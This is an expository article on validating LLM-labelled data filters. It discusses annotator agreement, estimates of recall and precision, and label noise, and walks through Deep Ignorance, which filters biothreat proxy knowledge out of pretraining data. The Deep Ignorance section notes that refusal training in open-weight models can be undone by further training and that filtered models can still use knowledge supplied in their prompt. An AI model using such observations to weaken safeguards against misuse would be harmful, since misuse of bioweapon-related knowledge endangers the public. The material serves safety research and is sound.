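The scoring against the Charter had a weaker check than the sorting. The team had Qwen3-32B write progressively worse versions of good answers, then tested whether the same model gave them lower scores. Support for the Charter's principles was high among 163 Swiss residents surveyed, but they weren't asked whether the model applied those principles correctly.

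### Educational scores in 35 languages

In *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) had people check educational scores using FineWeb-Edu's own rubric. They took 511 English pages that Llama 3 had already scored for that dataset, 100 for each score from 0 to 4 and the 11 available with a 5. Fifteen people labelled the pages, and each page received three separate scores. In a pilot, some of the labellers partly misunderstood the task despite having the written instructions, so the team added a training session.

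At least two of the three readers gave the same score for 78.5% of the pages, and the highest and lowest scores were at most two points apart for 86%. The researchers regard this as high agreement, but it is less reassuring for a filter with a cut-off, because scores of 2, 3 and 4 count as close even though the readers disagree about whether to keep the page.

The team compared the models with the readers using Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the pages. A model that scores every page one point too low still gets a perfect 1. Gemma-3-27B was the best of the tested models at ordering pages but relatively poor at giving the exact score. With such a model, keeping the top-scoring pages, such as the top 10%, is safer than keeping every page above a fixed score.

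The readers labelled only the English pages. The researchers translated these into 35 other European languages, using DeepL for 22 and GPT-4o for 13, and gave each translation the human score of its original. The test therefore measures how well a model judges English pages translated into Estonian, for example, but not pages originally written in Estonian, which may follow another school curriculum or have other kinds of clutter. Most models performed similarly across the languages. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest, was much worse than the rest.

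Three models then labelled up to 500,000 pages per language to train small students. On average, the students' scores agreed slightly better with the human readers than their teachers' did. This is direct evidence that students can correct some of their teachers' errors, as might have happened with Atlantic-CC, although part of the gain came from the students' fractional scores. The students did noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque.

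### How many decisions a check covers

Human checks are often smaller than they look. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROBCT, five datasets that test whether a model's predictions are logically consistent. The researchers generated the items automatically from databases of facts, so some were ungrammatical, ambiguous or obscure. A closed GPT model from OpenAI removed these, and two members of the research team checked 50 items per dataset.

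Both annotators put the filter's precision at 88% or higher on every dataset. These estimates rest on few items, because the 50 items came from the unfiltered pool and precision depends only on those the filter accepted, between 22 and 38 per dataset. The lowest estimate corresponds to 22 correct out of 25, with an interval of 70% to 96%. Even the highest, 28 out of 28, is compatible with a true precision of 88%.

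The annotators also judged the items that the filter rejected, which allows a rough estimate of its recall. One dataset tests simple implications, such as that a golden retriever is a dog and therefore a mammal. Both annotators accepted 39 of its 50 items. The filter accepted 22, at most 20 of which both annotators had accepted, so it lost about half of the good items. That loss is acceptable in a test set with items to spare, provided that the lost items don't differ systematically from those kept.

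Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, measured recall but not precision. They used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to clean two sets of test questions about technical manuals. The model rated each question-answer pair from 1 to 10, and the team kept only those rated 10. Of 100 questions that experts had examined, 24 were vague, incomplete or impossible to understand without their source. The filter removed 17 of these 24, or about 71% (interval 51% to 85%).

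The paper doesn't report how many good questions the filter removed, but its totals allow an estimate. In the larger set, the filter removed 32% of all questions. The experts had found 30% of their sample from that set to be ill-formed, and removing 71% of those would account for 21% of the set. The other 10% or so were probably good questions, about one in seven of all the good ones. The same calculation gives about one in six for the smaller set. These estimates are loose because only 50 questions from each set were examined.

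### Estimating recall from discarded texts

A filter's recall is harder to measure than its precision, because the good texts it missed are scattered among a much larger number of rejected ones. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a study of hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They first had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct select the comments about immigration, and it kept 25,974 of the 277,902 comments they had from political parties' accounts.

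To check whether the filter had discarded relevant comments, the researchers gave 500 of the discards to GPT-5.2, a closed OpenAI model, which found none about immigration. If 0.6% of the discards had been relevant, a sample of 500 would still have contained none about one time in twenty. So even if GPT-5.2 made no mistakes, the filter could have lost about 1,500 relevant comments, a small number next to the 25,974 it kept. A larger worry is that both models might miss the same comments, such as those with coded or ironic references. The researchers acknowledge that a human check would be stronger.

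A low error rate among discards can still mean poor recall when there are many discards. Suppose that a filter keeps 1 million of 10 million texts, that 88% of the kept texts are good, and that 5% of the discards are good too:

- good texts kept: 1,000,000 × 0.88 = 880,000
- good texts discarded: 9,000,000 × 0.05 = 450,000
- recall: 880,000 / (880,000 + 450,000) = 66%

The filter loses a third of the good material, although 95% of its discards were correct. Most of the uncertainty about recall comes from estimating the share of discards that were good, here 5%. If that figure is based on 10 good texts among 200, its interval runs from 2.7% to 9.0%, and recall could be anywhere from 52% to 78%. Precision matters less, because varying it across its whole range, from 76% to 94%, changes recall only from 63% to 68% when the 5% is fixed.

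Readers should therefore see more discards than kept texts. They can use their time better still if the team divides the discards into strata, which are groups sampled separately. Texts that narrowly missed the cut-off are a natural stratum, since many of the filter's mistakes will be there:

| Stratum | Texts | Read | Good | Estimated good texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1,000,000 | 50 | 44 | 880,000 |
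| Discarded, just below the cut-off | 1,000,000 | 200 | 58 | 290,000 |
| Discarded, further below | 8,000,000 | 200 | 4 | 160,000 |

Each good text must count in proportion to the number of texts it represents. The estimated number of good texts in a stratum is its size multiplied by the share of good texts in its sample, and the weighted recall is again 880,000 / 1,330,000, or 66%. Without weights, the 106 texts the readers judged good would give 44/106, or 42%. More reading would help most in the bottom stratum, where one additional good text would add 40,000 to the estimate, compared with 5,000 in the middle one.

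*Whose Values?* (2025), a study of social-media posts, tested a classifier that decided whether posts were comprehensible. Three people read 100 posts it had accepted and 100 it had rejected. They judged 121 comprehensible and 79 not, and the team dropped some of the comprehensible ones to make the two groups equal. On this balanced set, precision was 72% and recall 70%. These figures apply to the full collection of posts only if about half of them are comprehensible, which may be roughly true here. For a rare category, the same design without reweighting the sample would make precision look far too high.

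Missing weights can also distort a comparison of totals. Hakimi and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 called 21.8% of the 25,974 comments hostile, close to the 21.7% in their human-labelled test set. But they drew the test set from a sample in which 40% of comments were meant to be ones marked hostile under another version of the prompt, compared with 30% in the full pool. If the sample met that target, the human rate in the full pool would be between 16% and 22%, so GPT-5.2 may have called up to a third more comments hostile than people would have.

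Whatever the design, the team should draw the sample from the whole pool, because a test set that the filter helped to select can leave out texts it misjudged. The readers shouldn't know what the filter decided, and they should see kept and discarded texts in mixed order. Hakimi and colleagues paid about 8 cents per label for comments, so 2,000 labels would have cost about $170, though web pages take longer to read.

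### When readers disagree

Clearer instructions can reduce some of the disagreement between annotators. Hakimi and colleagues first asked a single question about hostility, and their annotators' kappa was only 0.175. They then asked two questions instead: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.43 to 0.49 for this version. Annotators agreed more on the subject of a comment than on its hostility.

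Raters who still disagree after training and clearer questions may have real differences of opinion. A majority vote hides these differences because it counts a two-to-one decision the same as a unanimous one. Reporting the results for unanimous texts separately helps. In *Whose Values?*, the classifier's accuracy was 70% against the majority and 74% on posts where all three raters agreed. If a model makes many mistakes even on unanimous texts, the category's vagueness doesn't explain them.

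Another option is to keep the votes as a soft label. A text with two votes out of three counts as about two-thirds good, and a filter that keeps it gets partial credit. More elaborate methods estimate how reliable each annotator is and give the careful ones more weight. This works if annotators differ in care, but it may discount a minority view if they differ in values.

In the TikTok study, the majority vote was fairly reliable even though individual votes were noisy. An expert who relabelled 120 comments without seeing the earlier votes matched the majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the vote had been unanimous. The expert's average kappa with individual annotators was 0.65, compared with 0.47 between the annotators themselves.

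### The alternative annotator test

If people disagree, it is unreasonable to expect a model to match all of them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a fairer standard, which is whether the model could take the place of one of the annotators. The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same texts, and 50 to 100 texts may be enough. It works as follows:

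1. Leave out one annotator and compare both this person's label and the model's label with those of the remaining annotators.
2. Count the share of texts on which the model is at least as close to the others as the person is, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the model. A tie counts for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus a tolerance ε.
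4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for the number of tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The tolerance is there because a model is cheaper than a person. The researchers suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, whose time is expensive, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. Suppose that on 100 texts the model is closer to the others on 10, the person is closer on 12, and they tie on the other 78. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 0.88 and the person's is 0.90. With a tolerance of 0.1, the model's share must be significantly above 0.80, which it just is at the usual 5% level, before any correction for repeated tests.

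A pass means the model is an acceptable substitute for these particular annotators, including their shared prejudices. Like raw agreement, the basic test also works poorly for rare categories. If 3% of the texts are good and all the annotators recognise them, a model that discards everything would pass easily with a tolerance of 0.1. To prevent this, the sample would need many more good texts, or weights that make them count for more.

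### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to correct a figure calculated from model labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). To estimate an average, such as the share of good texts in a corpus, it starts from the model's average on all N texts and adds the average error on n randomly chosen texts that people have also labelled:

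estimate = (1/N) Σ f(x) + (1/n) Σ (y − f(x))

Here f(x) is the model's label and y is the human label, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. In the earlier example, the filter kept 10% of the 10 million texts. In a typical random sample of 1,000, readers would find 45 good texts the filter had discarded and 12 bad ones it had kept. The average error is (45 − 12) / 1,000, or 3.3%, so the corrected estimate is 13.3%, which is the true share.

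Three ways to estimate this share can be compared:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels only | 10.0% | almost zero, but wrong by 3.3 points |
| 1,000 human labels only | 13.3% | ± 2.1 points |
| Both combined | 13.3% | ± 1.5 points |

Matching the combined margin with human labels alone would take about 2,060 labelled texts. The combined method needs fewer because the model's errors vary less from text to text than the labels do. A poor model's errors can vary more than the labels, and the basic method then gives a wider margin than human labels alone.

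The guarantee holds only if the human-labelled texts are a random sample of the same corpus and the team hasn't used them to train the model or choose its prompt. The correction also applies only to the overall figure. A team can learn from it that its filter misses 450,000 good texts, but not which ones, and the filtered dataset doesn't change.

### Wrong conclusions from model labels

Researchers also use model labels to test hypotheses, for example that one kind of website has more educational text than another. If the model's error rates differ between the two kinds, the labels can show a difference where none exists. Suppose that 10% of both news pages and forum pages are good, and that a labeller finds 95% of the good news pages but only 70% of the good forum pages, without labelling any bad pages as good. It would therefore label 9.5% of news pages and 7% of forum pages as good. With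 10,000 pages of each kind, this false difference is highly statistically significant, and adding more pages makes it more significant.

Hakimi and colleagues found errors of this sort. Classifiers trained on labels from GPT-5.2 with the two-question prompt had a similar balance of false alarms and misses to those trained on human labels. Other combinations of model and prompt marked too many comments about border control and economic competition as hostile. A study that used those labels to find which topics attract the most hostility would partly measure the model's tendency to over-label these topics.

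Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusions. They used 18 language models to repeat 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social-science studies, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the model labels and compared each conclusion with the one human labels supported. A conclusion could be wrong because it reported a false effect, missed a real one, or got an effect's direction or size wrong.

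The best models in the study led to a wrong conclusion for about one in three hypotheses, and small models for about half. More accurate models led to fewer wrong conclusions, but high accuracy didn't remove the risk. Mistakes were more common when the true effect was small, so results close to the significance threshold deserve the most suspicion. The study's human labels are also imperfect, and some of the disagreements may be human errors.

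The word "hacking" covers honest choices as well as deliberate abuse. Researchers must choose a model and a prompt, and reasonable choices can give different answers, as the 16 accuracies for Apertus show. Someone who wants a particular result can try a few models and paraphrased prompts until one produces it. Fixing the model and prompt before looking at the results would limit this, as would choosing them by their agreement with human labels.

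Baumann and colleagues found that human labels helped reduce false effects and select better models. Standard methods for correcting regression results with a small set of human labels, which are related to prediction-powered inference, were less successful overall, producing fewer false effects but missing more real ones. With few human labels, the corrected margins of error are often too wide to show a small effect, and only more human labels or a labeller that makes fewer errors can narrow them.

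## Deep Ignorance: a biology filter built on a model's labels and rewrites

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is a project that tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of language models by removing the relevant text before training. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, carried it out with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Developers more often train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can reverse this with a little further training. The researchers expected a model that had never learned the material to be much harder to misuse.

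The team filtered for proxy knowledge instead of working with truly dangerous text. Proxy knowledge is biology that is fairly harmless in itself but closely related to what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon. The public benchmark WMDP-Bio tests it with 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. Its makers also compiled 24,453 scientific papers that contain proxy knowledge, including the ones behind the questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology. These collections provided human labels for papers, but about 95% of the project's training tokens came from the web dataset DCLM, which had no such labels, so the team used Llama models to make up for the missing labels.

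### Keywords, labels and rewrites

To build a blocklist, Llama 3.3 70B first extracted specialised terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers, then reviewed each term separately to confirm its relevance to biological risk. The team kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in proxy papers, which left 6,178. The blocklist flags any document that contains two or more of these terms. More than 90% of documents pass this simple text search, so no model has to read them.

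The same model then labelled 74,865 web pages that the blocklist had flagged, answering 1 if a page contained proxy knowledge and 0 if it didn't. The team chose a prompt that performed well on part of its labelled data. The prompt's instructions were to answer 1 in borderline cases and to lean towards 1 for technical text about Covid-19. Even so, Llama answered 1 for only 8,538 pages, or 11%.

The rewrites addressed another weakness of the human labels. A classifier trained on scientific papers might not recognise proxy knowledge when it appears on the web in lectures, news articles or exam questions. A Llama model therefore rewrote every proxy paper, and a sample of other papers, as a lecture, an exam and an article. It is unclear which Llama model this was. O'Brien and colleagues name Llama 3.1 8B in their account of the data but Llama 3.3 70B next to the prompts, and EleutherAI's blog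 post about the project, *Deep Ignorance*, also names the larger model. The smaller model would be more likely to garble technical detail.

The papers, rewrites and labelled web pages provided 198,184 training examples for a small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, a recent relative of BERT. The classifier rereads the documents flagged by the blocklist to keep the harmless ones. It scores each part of a document between 0 and 1. The team set a strict threshold, so the filter removes a document if any part scores above 0.0105. Building and running the full filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train one of the project's models, and about half of that went into the rewrites.

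### Labels that rewrites inherit

Each rewrite received the label of its source paper. This label inheritance saved the team from labelling some 90,000 rewrites, but it is valid only if a rewrite keeps the content that justified the label. Suppose a reader labels the kettle page as containing cleaning instructions, and a model then turns the page into a quiz with the single question "What is limescale?" The quiz inherits the label even though it contains no instructions.

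Under the lecture and article prompts, the model must keep all technical terms, numbers and statistical findings. Under the exam prompt, it must write multiple-choice questions on technical knowledge that is likely to be unique to the paper, and a short exam can't cover a whole paper. If one exam in three left out the proxy knowledge, about 5,000 of the 67,517 positive training examples would be mislabelled. This label noise would be systematic, because all of those examples would be exams.

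Errors in the other direction are also possible. The lecture prompt asks the model to add "relevant examples and real-world connections". A lecture based on a general paper could therefore include material about a dangerous pathogen that the paper never mentions, and still count as a negative example.

O'Brien and colleagues report no check of whether the rewrites kept the relevant content. They put all versions of a paper in the same part of the data, so the classifier was never tested on a rewrite of a paper it had trained on. This avoids inflating the test score, but it can't reveal wrong labels, because the rewrites in the test set also inherited their labels from the original papers.

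The team's test of the blocklist offers some indirect evidence. The test set contained 9,782 positive documents, of which 7,338 were rewrites and the rest papers, and the blocklist missed about 194 of them. Even if every missed document was a rewrite, 97% of the positive rewrites still contained at least two blocked terms, so the technical vocabulary evidently survived rewriting. But the blocklist also flagged about half of the negative documents, so a text can easily contain the vocabulary without the proxy knowledge.

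Rewriting may also have taught the classifier to treat Llama's style, or the format of a lecture or exam, as a sign of proxy knowledge. The team rewrote all the proxy papers but only a sample of the others, so rewrites make up 68% of the positive training examples and 14% of the negative ones. A classifier could therefore lower its training error a little by relying on these cues. It is unknown whether this happened, but comparing the false-alarm rates on rewritten and original general papers would show it. A biologist could also estimate how many labels were wrong by reading a hundred rewrites without knowing their labels.

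### A test set that the blocklist had selected

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist twice, first on papers and their rewrites, and then with Llama-labelled web pages added:

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewrites | 58.28% | 98.02% |
| Papers, rewrites and web pages | 44.02% | 98.21% |

Deep Ignorance describes the recall as near-perfect and concludes that the filter probably catches the vast majority of proxy documents. The second test doesn't support this conclusion, because the team took its web pages from those the blocklist had already flagged. The same blocklist will flag all of them again, so the pages Llama labelled negative count as false alarms, the pages it labelled positive count as successes, and none can count as a miss.

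It was almost certainly the same blocklist. Llama had labelled 1,027 of the added web pages positive and 6,637 negative. The published percentages imply that adding these pages gave the blocklist about 1,027 more correct detections and 6,636 more false alarms, which means that, allowing for rounding, it flagged every added page.

A smaller example shows how the numbers move. Suppose that a test set has 100 positive and 100 negative papers, and that the blocklist flags 98 of the positive and 70 of the negative ones. The team then adds 80 flagged web pages, 10 of which the labeller calls positive. Suppose also that the web contains another 10 positive pages that the blocklist missed, which a test set of flagged pages leaves out:

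| Test set | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 papers | 98 | 2 | 70 | 58.3% | 98.0% |
| With 80 flagged web pages | 108 | 2 | 140 | 43.5% | 98.2% |
| With the 10 missed pages as well | 108 | 12 | 140 | 43.5% | 90.0% |

The blocklist misses half of the positive web pages in this example, yet its recall rises when the test includes the flagged pages. The first two rows are also very close to the real results, so those results are compatible both with a blocklist that catches nearly all proxy pages on the web and with one that catches half of them.

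Flagged pages are suitable for measuring precision, but mixing them with papers makes the 44% arbitrary, because it depends on how many web pages the team happened to add. With ten times as many, it would have been about 21%. It is more useful to look at the flagged web pages alone, of which Llama labelled 11% positive. If those pages were typical, then of the 34.5 million documents that the blocklist flagged in the main training set, Llama would have labelled about 3.9 million positive and more than 30 million negative.

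The 98% recall is a fair measurement for scientific papers, because Llama had not extracted the blocked terms from the test papers. But the test papers came from the same collection as the papers it had used, and three quarters of the positive test documents were rewrites by a model instructed to keep technical terms. A web page that explained the same biology in plain words might contain no blocked terms.

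Measuring recall on the web requires labelling pages that the blocklist did not flag. If the blocklist had missed as many proxy pages as it caught, about 1% of the unflagged pages would contain proxy knowledge, and a random sample of 5,000 would include around 50 of them. Labelling that sample would have increased Llama's 75,000 labelled pages by about 7%. Pages with exactly one blocked term would have been good ones to check first.

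Llama's labels would still be a weak reference for this purpose, because Llama also supplied the blocked terms. If it doesn't recognise a subject as relevant to biological risk, it may leave the subject's terms off the blocklist and also label pages about it negative. Those pages would then count as correct rejections, because the filter's result would match the label. A human expert would have to label at least some of the pages to detect this.

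### What the filtered models knew

To test whether the filter achieved its purpose, the team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens contained more scientific text and more instructions. One model received unfiltered data. The "strong filter" removed every document that the blocklist flagged. The "weak filter" did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the last 50 billion it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared.

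Some WMDP-Bio questions are easy to guess, and always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore removed 405 questions that three language models all answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868, called the robust subset, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the model with the strong filter 34.7% and the model with the weak filter 33.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about half of the margin over chance. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from Anthropic, reports a 33% reduction relative to chance on a test that also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

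Llama 3.3 70B was one of the three models that selected the robust subset, but this doesn't seem to have favoured the filter. On the questions left out of that subset, the strong filter lowered accuracy even more, from 73.3% to 49.1%. The team also ran a version of the test that doesn't show the model the options and instead compares the probabilities it assigns to the answers. On this version, the unfiltered model scored 36.3%, while the filtered models scored 24.4% and 26.8%, close to chance.

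Filtering had little effect on other abilities. The average over four general benchmarks was 56.1% without a filter, 55.5% with the strong one and 57.9% with the weak one. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

Since the models differed only in their training data, these results are good evidence that much of the unfiltered model's knowledge of the subject came from the removed documents. They are weaker evidence about biothreat knowledge in general, because the blocked terms came from the same collection of papers as the benchmark's questions. A filter that missed a neighbouring subject could still produce a model with a low WMDP-Bio score.

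Filtering also made the knowledge harder to restore. After further training on 300 million tokens of proxy papers, the filtered models improved but still performed worse than the unfiltered one. But they could use the information when it appeared in their prompt. By autumn 2026, the project's lead researcher had become more cautious. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien (2026) worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering" and argues that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe.

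### From the whole filter to a single label

The benchmark results can't show which of the 34.5 million documents removed from the main training set should have been kept. A filter that discarded every text about biology would probably have reduced WMDP-Bio scores at least as much. The strong filter's result also has little to do with Llama's page labels or the rewrites, which served mainly to train the classifier that the strong filter doesn't use.

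Runs in which the classifier reviewed flagged documents throughout training are more informative about the labels. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page that accompanies the released models, gives their scores, which for the unfiltered and strong-filter models differ slightly from those in the paper's main comparison:

| Filter | Documents removed from the first 500 billion tokens | Robust subset | Options hidden |
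|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Blocklist and classifier, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 38.0% | 29.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier, threshold 0.0105 | not reported | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 35.4% | 24.4% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed 0.94% of the documents. Llama would have labelled 0.96% positive (11.4% of the flagged 8.42%), so the classifier had evidently learned to give positive labels about as often as Llama, though it may have chosen different documents.

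Removing this small share of the text clearly reduced the model's knowledge, but much of it remained. On the test with hidden options, most of the remaining knowledge disappeared only at the lower threshold, so documents that the classifier rated as probably harmless must have taught the model a good deal. Llama may have labelled such documents negative, or the classifier may have failed to reproduce Llama's positive labels. The scores don't show which explanation is right. The evidence is also limited, because the results at the two thresholds differ by only 24 questions on one test and 39 on the other, and only one model was trained at each threshold.

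The blocklist alone did no better than the blocklist with the classifier at its low threshold, even though Llama would have labelled nearly nine in ten of the documents the blocklist removed as negative. Wrongly removing a document does little harm in this setting, because the corpus has plenty of other text to replace it and the loss is unlikely to show up on general benchmarks. EleutherAI concludes in its blog post that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That may not hold for smaller or more specialised corpora. Researchers can measure the harm from wrong labels more directly by corrupting labels on purpose, as one team did with a medical-text filter.

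O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. They didn't measure precision or recall on the actual training data because, they say, labelling large amounts of text is difficult. A few hundred labels, however, would have given a useful estimate of precision. They looked at several randomly chosen documents from each source. The sampled documents that the weak filter removed from the last 50 billion tokens include a news report on oil prices, an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of Covid-19, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Both the blocklist and the classifier had flagged all three.

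In the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) also compared the removed documents with the expert-selected papers as training material. A model learned less proxy knowledge from the removed documents, even those with the highest classifier scores, than from the same amount of text from the papers.

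## A medical-text filter with deliberately corrupted labels

The Deep Ignorance results left open how much harm the wrong labels had done. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured such harm directly by adding errors to a working filter. They removed medical text from pretraining data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because the models they could train with their budget have too little knowledge of dangerous subjects for its loss to be detectable. They aimed to train a model with little knowledge of medicine but intact knowledge of biology and everything else.

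The filter works on single tokens. During training, the model either reads medical tokens without learning to predict them or sees a placeholder instead. To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. Claude 3.5 Haiku described what each feature responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the 600 medical ones. Both are closed models from Anthropic. A token counts as medical if at least two of these 600 features respond strongly to it, or if at least one responds and the token is next to a medical token. Claude Sonnet 4 alone labelled whole documents. The results therefore concern label errors in general, not open-weight labellers in particular.

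A 224-million-parameter classifier learned from 8.2 million of these token labels and then filtered FineWeb-Edu. The largest model trained on the filtered data, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text as badly as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When the filter removed whole documents instead of individual tokens, the fraction was about 1/30.

### Flipping the filter's decisions

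To simulate a worse classifier, Rathi and Radford flipped each of its decisions with probability r and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the result. A decision is correct after this step if it was correct and stayed, or was wrong and flipped:

error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Here a is the classifier's accuracy before the flips, 0.89. At a flip rate of 0.10, the error rises from 11% to 1 − 0.801 − 0.011 = 18.8%. The 11% measures disagreement with the labels from Gemma 2's features, so a human reader could find a higher or lower error.

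Each further 10% of flips adds the same 7.8 points of error, but the damage was very uneven. Small increases from the starting point made the filter much less effective, while later ones made less and less difference. Simple proportions suggest why. Suppose that one token in five is medical and that the classifier is equally accurate on medical and other tokens:

| Flip rate | Error | Medical share of the text that remains |
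|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.2 | 26.6% | 8.3% |
| 0.3 | 34.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.4 | 42.2% | 15.4% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 20.0% |

The first step nearly doubles the medical share, and the last step raises it by less than a third. At a flip rate of 0.5, the filter discards tokens at random, so the remaining text has the same medical share as the original.

Flipping labels also discards useful text, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the medical tokens that the filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) varied only the amount of unwanted text that the filter missed. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. The model's Spanish improved quickly when the filter missed even a few Spanish stories.

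Shilov and colleagues propose a training method that tolerates such misses. It reserves some of the model's parameters for the unwanted subject, lets text labelled as that subject change only those parameters, and deletes them after training. Unlabelled Spanish stories also changed mainly the reserved parameters, so they did less harm than they did with filtering. In a test on Wikipedia, the method slowed learning of general knowledge by 6%.

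### What a stricter filter costs

Lowering a filter's threshold, as Deep Ignorance did, can also compensate for its errors, because it raises recall, though it lowers precision. Rathi and Radford found that aggressive filtering brought models closer to the goal of little medical knowledge and good general ability, provided the models were large enough. Such filtering removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of the other text, from which a large model can still learn general abilities.

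The drawback is that models of any given size perform worse in all areas. If a filter removes half of all tokens when only a fifth of the corpus is medical, it also removes at least three eighths of the non-medical text. A team with a small corpus may not be able to spare that much.

Rathi and Radford conclude that even a bad classifier can become a good filter if its threshold is lowered, but they varied the threshold of their best classifier, not of a corrupted one. A lower threshold catches medical tokens that the classifier scored slightly too low. It would not catch a token that the classifier scored near 1 but a random flip let through. Lowering the threshold therefore works only when the wrong decisions have borderline scores, so it won't fix the errors of a labeller that is confidently wrong about some kinds of text.

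### Students of weak labels

Token-level classifiers worked well even when trained on poor labels. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole documents or sentences, and each token inherited that label. This method is crude, because only half the tokens in documents classified as medical are medical according to the feature-based labels. Classifiers trained on the inherited labels were still only slightly worse than those trained on token labels.

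In another test, a weak classifier built on a 13-million-parameter model labelled the training data for a student built on the 224-million-parameter one. The student classified tokens better than its teacher did, but was consistently worse at classifying documents. The number of examples may explain part of the difference, because there were 8.2 million labelled tokens but only 128,000 labelled documents. A student needs many similar examples with mostly correct labels to overcome the effect of the wrong ones.

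### Why random errors cancel and systematic ones do not

Let p be the share of a certain kind of page, such as recipes, that a careful reader would keep. A labeller gives the opposite label with probability r, whatever the page contains. The share of these pages that get a "keep" label is then

q = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2r)(p − ½)

If r is below one half, the factor 1 − 2r is positive, so q is above one half exactly when p is, and the most likely label stays the same. For example, with p = 0.9 and r = 0.2, q is 0.74, and a student with enough examples still learns to keep recipes.

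Suppose the labeller mislabels 70% of pages in a regional dialect, and a reader would also keep 90% of those pages. The labeller then marks only 34% of them as worth keeping (q = 0.34), so the student learns to discard them. More labels from the same labeller reinforce the mistake. The overall error rate can still be low, because the dialect may account for only 1% of the corpus.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) extends this to general limits. It defines relative signal strength as the ratio of (q − ½) to (p − ½). For the recipes this is 0.6, and the paper's formula implies that a student needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels to compensate. Where noise reverses the most likely label, no method that uses only the noisy labels is guaranteed to recover the right one. If this affects a share ε of the texts and there are two classes, the unavoidable extra error is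 ε/2 in the worst case. The simplest approach, training as if the labels were correct, comes close to the best possible guarantee.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, a theoretical paper from 2016, gives conditions under which noise that varies between texts leaves the best classifier unchanged. In the formula above, r can differ between recipes and dialect pages as long as it stays below one half for each. But the formula assumes errors are equally likely in both directions. If a labeller wrongly rejects 40% of good pages and never accepts a bad one, pages of a kind with p = 0.8 get a "keep" label only 48% of the time, so the student learns to discard them.

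The harm in the flip experiment is consistent with this, because Rathi and Radford flipped the filter's final decisions after the classifier had finished learning, so no later student could average the errors out. Random noise in a teacher's labels is much less harmful than the same noise in those final decisions.

Experiments with text classifiers mostly fit the theory. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) reports that BERT lost only about 10% in accuracy on a news collection when 70% of its training labels were wrong. This is possible because the collection has four topics. If the wrong labels are spread evenly, the right topic still gets 30% of the labels, while each wrong one gets about 23%. On news in Hausa, where automatic rules had supplied the labels and about half were wrong, BERT lost up to 35%.

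The difference between random and realistic label errors may be small at lower noise levels. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on labels with either 15% random flips or errors modelled on those of real annotators. Both kinds of noise lowered the model's score slightly, with no significant difference between them.

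### A small labeller that found too many answers

ARHN, a method from LG AI Research for cleaning the training data of search engines, shows a labeller with errors that lean in one direction. Each example in such data has a query, a passage that answers it, and several "hard negatives", which are passages that look relevant but supposedly don't answer it. Some of them do, and training then teaches the search engine to avoid good results. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, had open-weight Qwen3 models correct the labels in two steps:

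1. The model copies a short answer from each passage word for word, or reports that there is none.
2. It ranks the copied answers. A negative whose answer ranks above that of the original positive becomes a positive. A negative with a lower-ranked answer is ambiguous, and the team discards it. Passages without an answer stay negative.

The results depended heavily on the size of the model:

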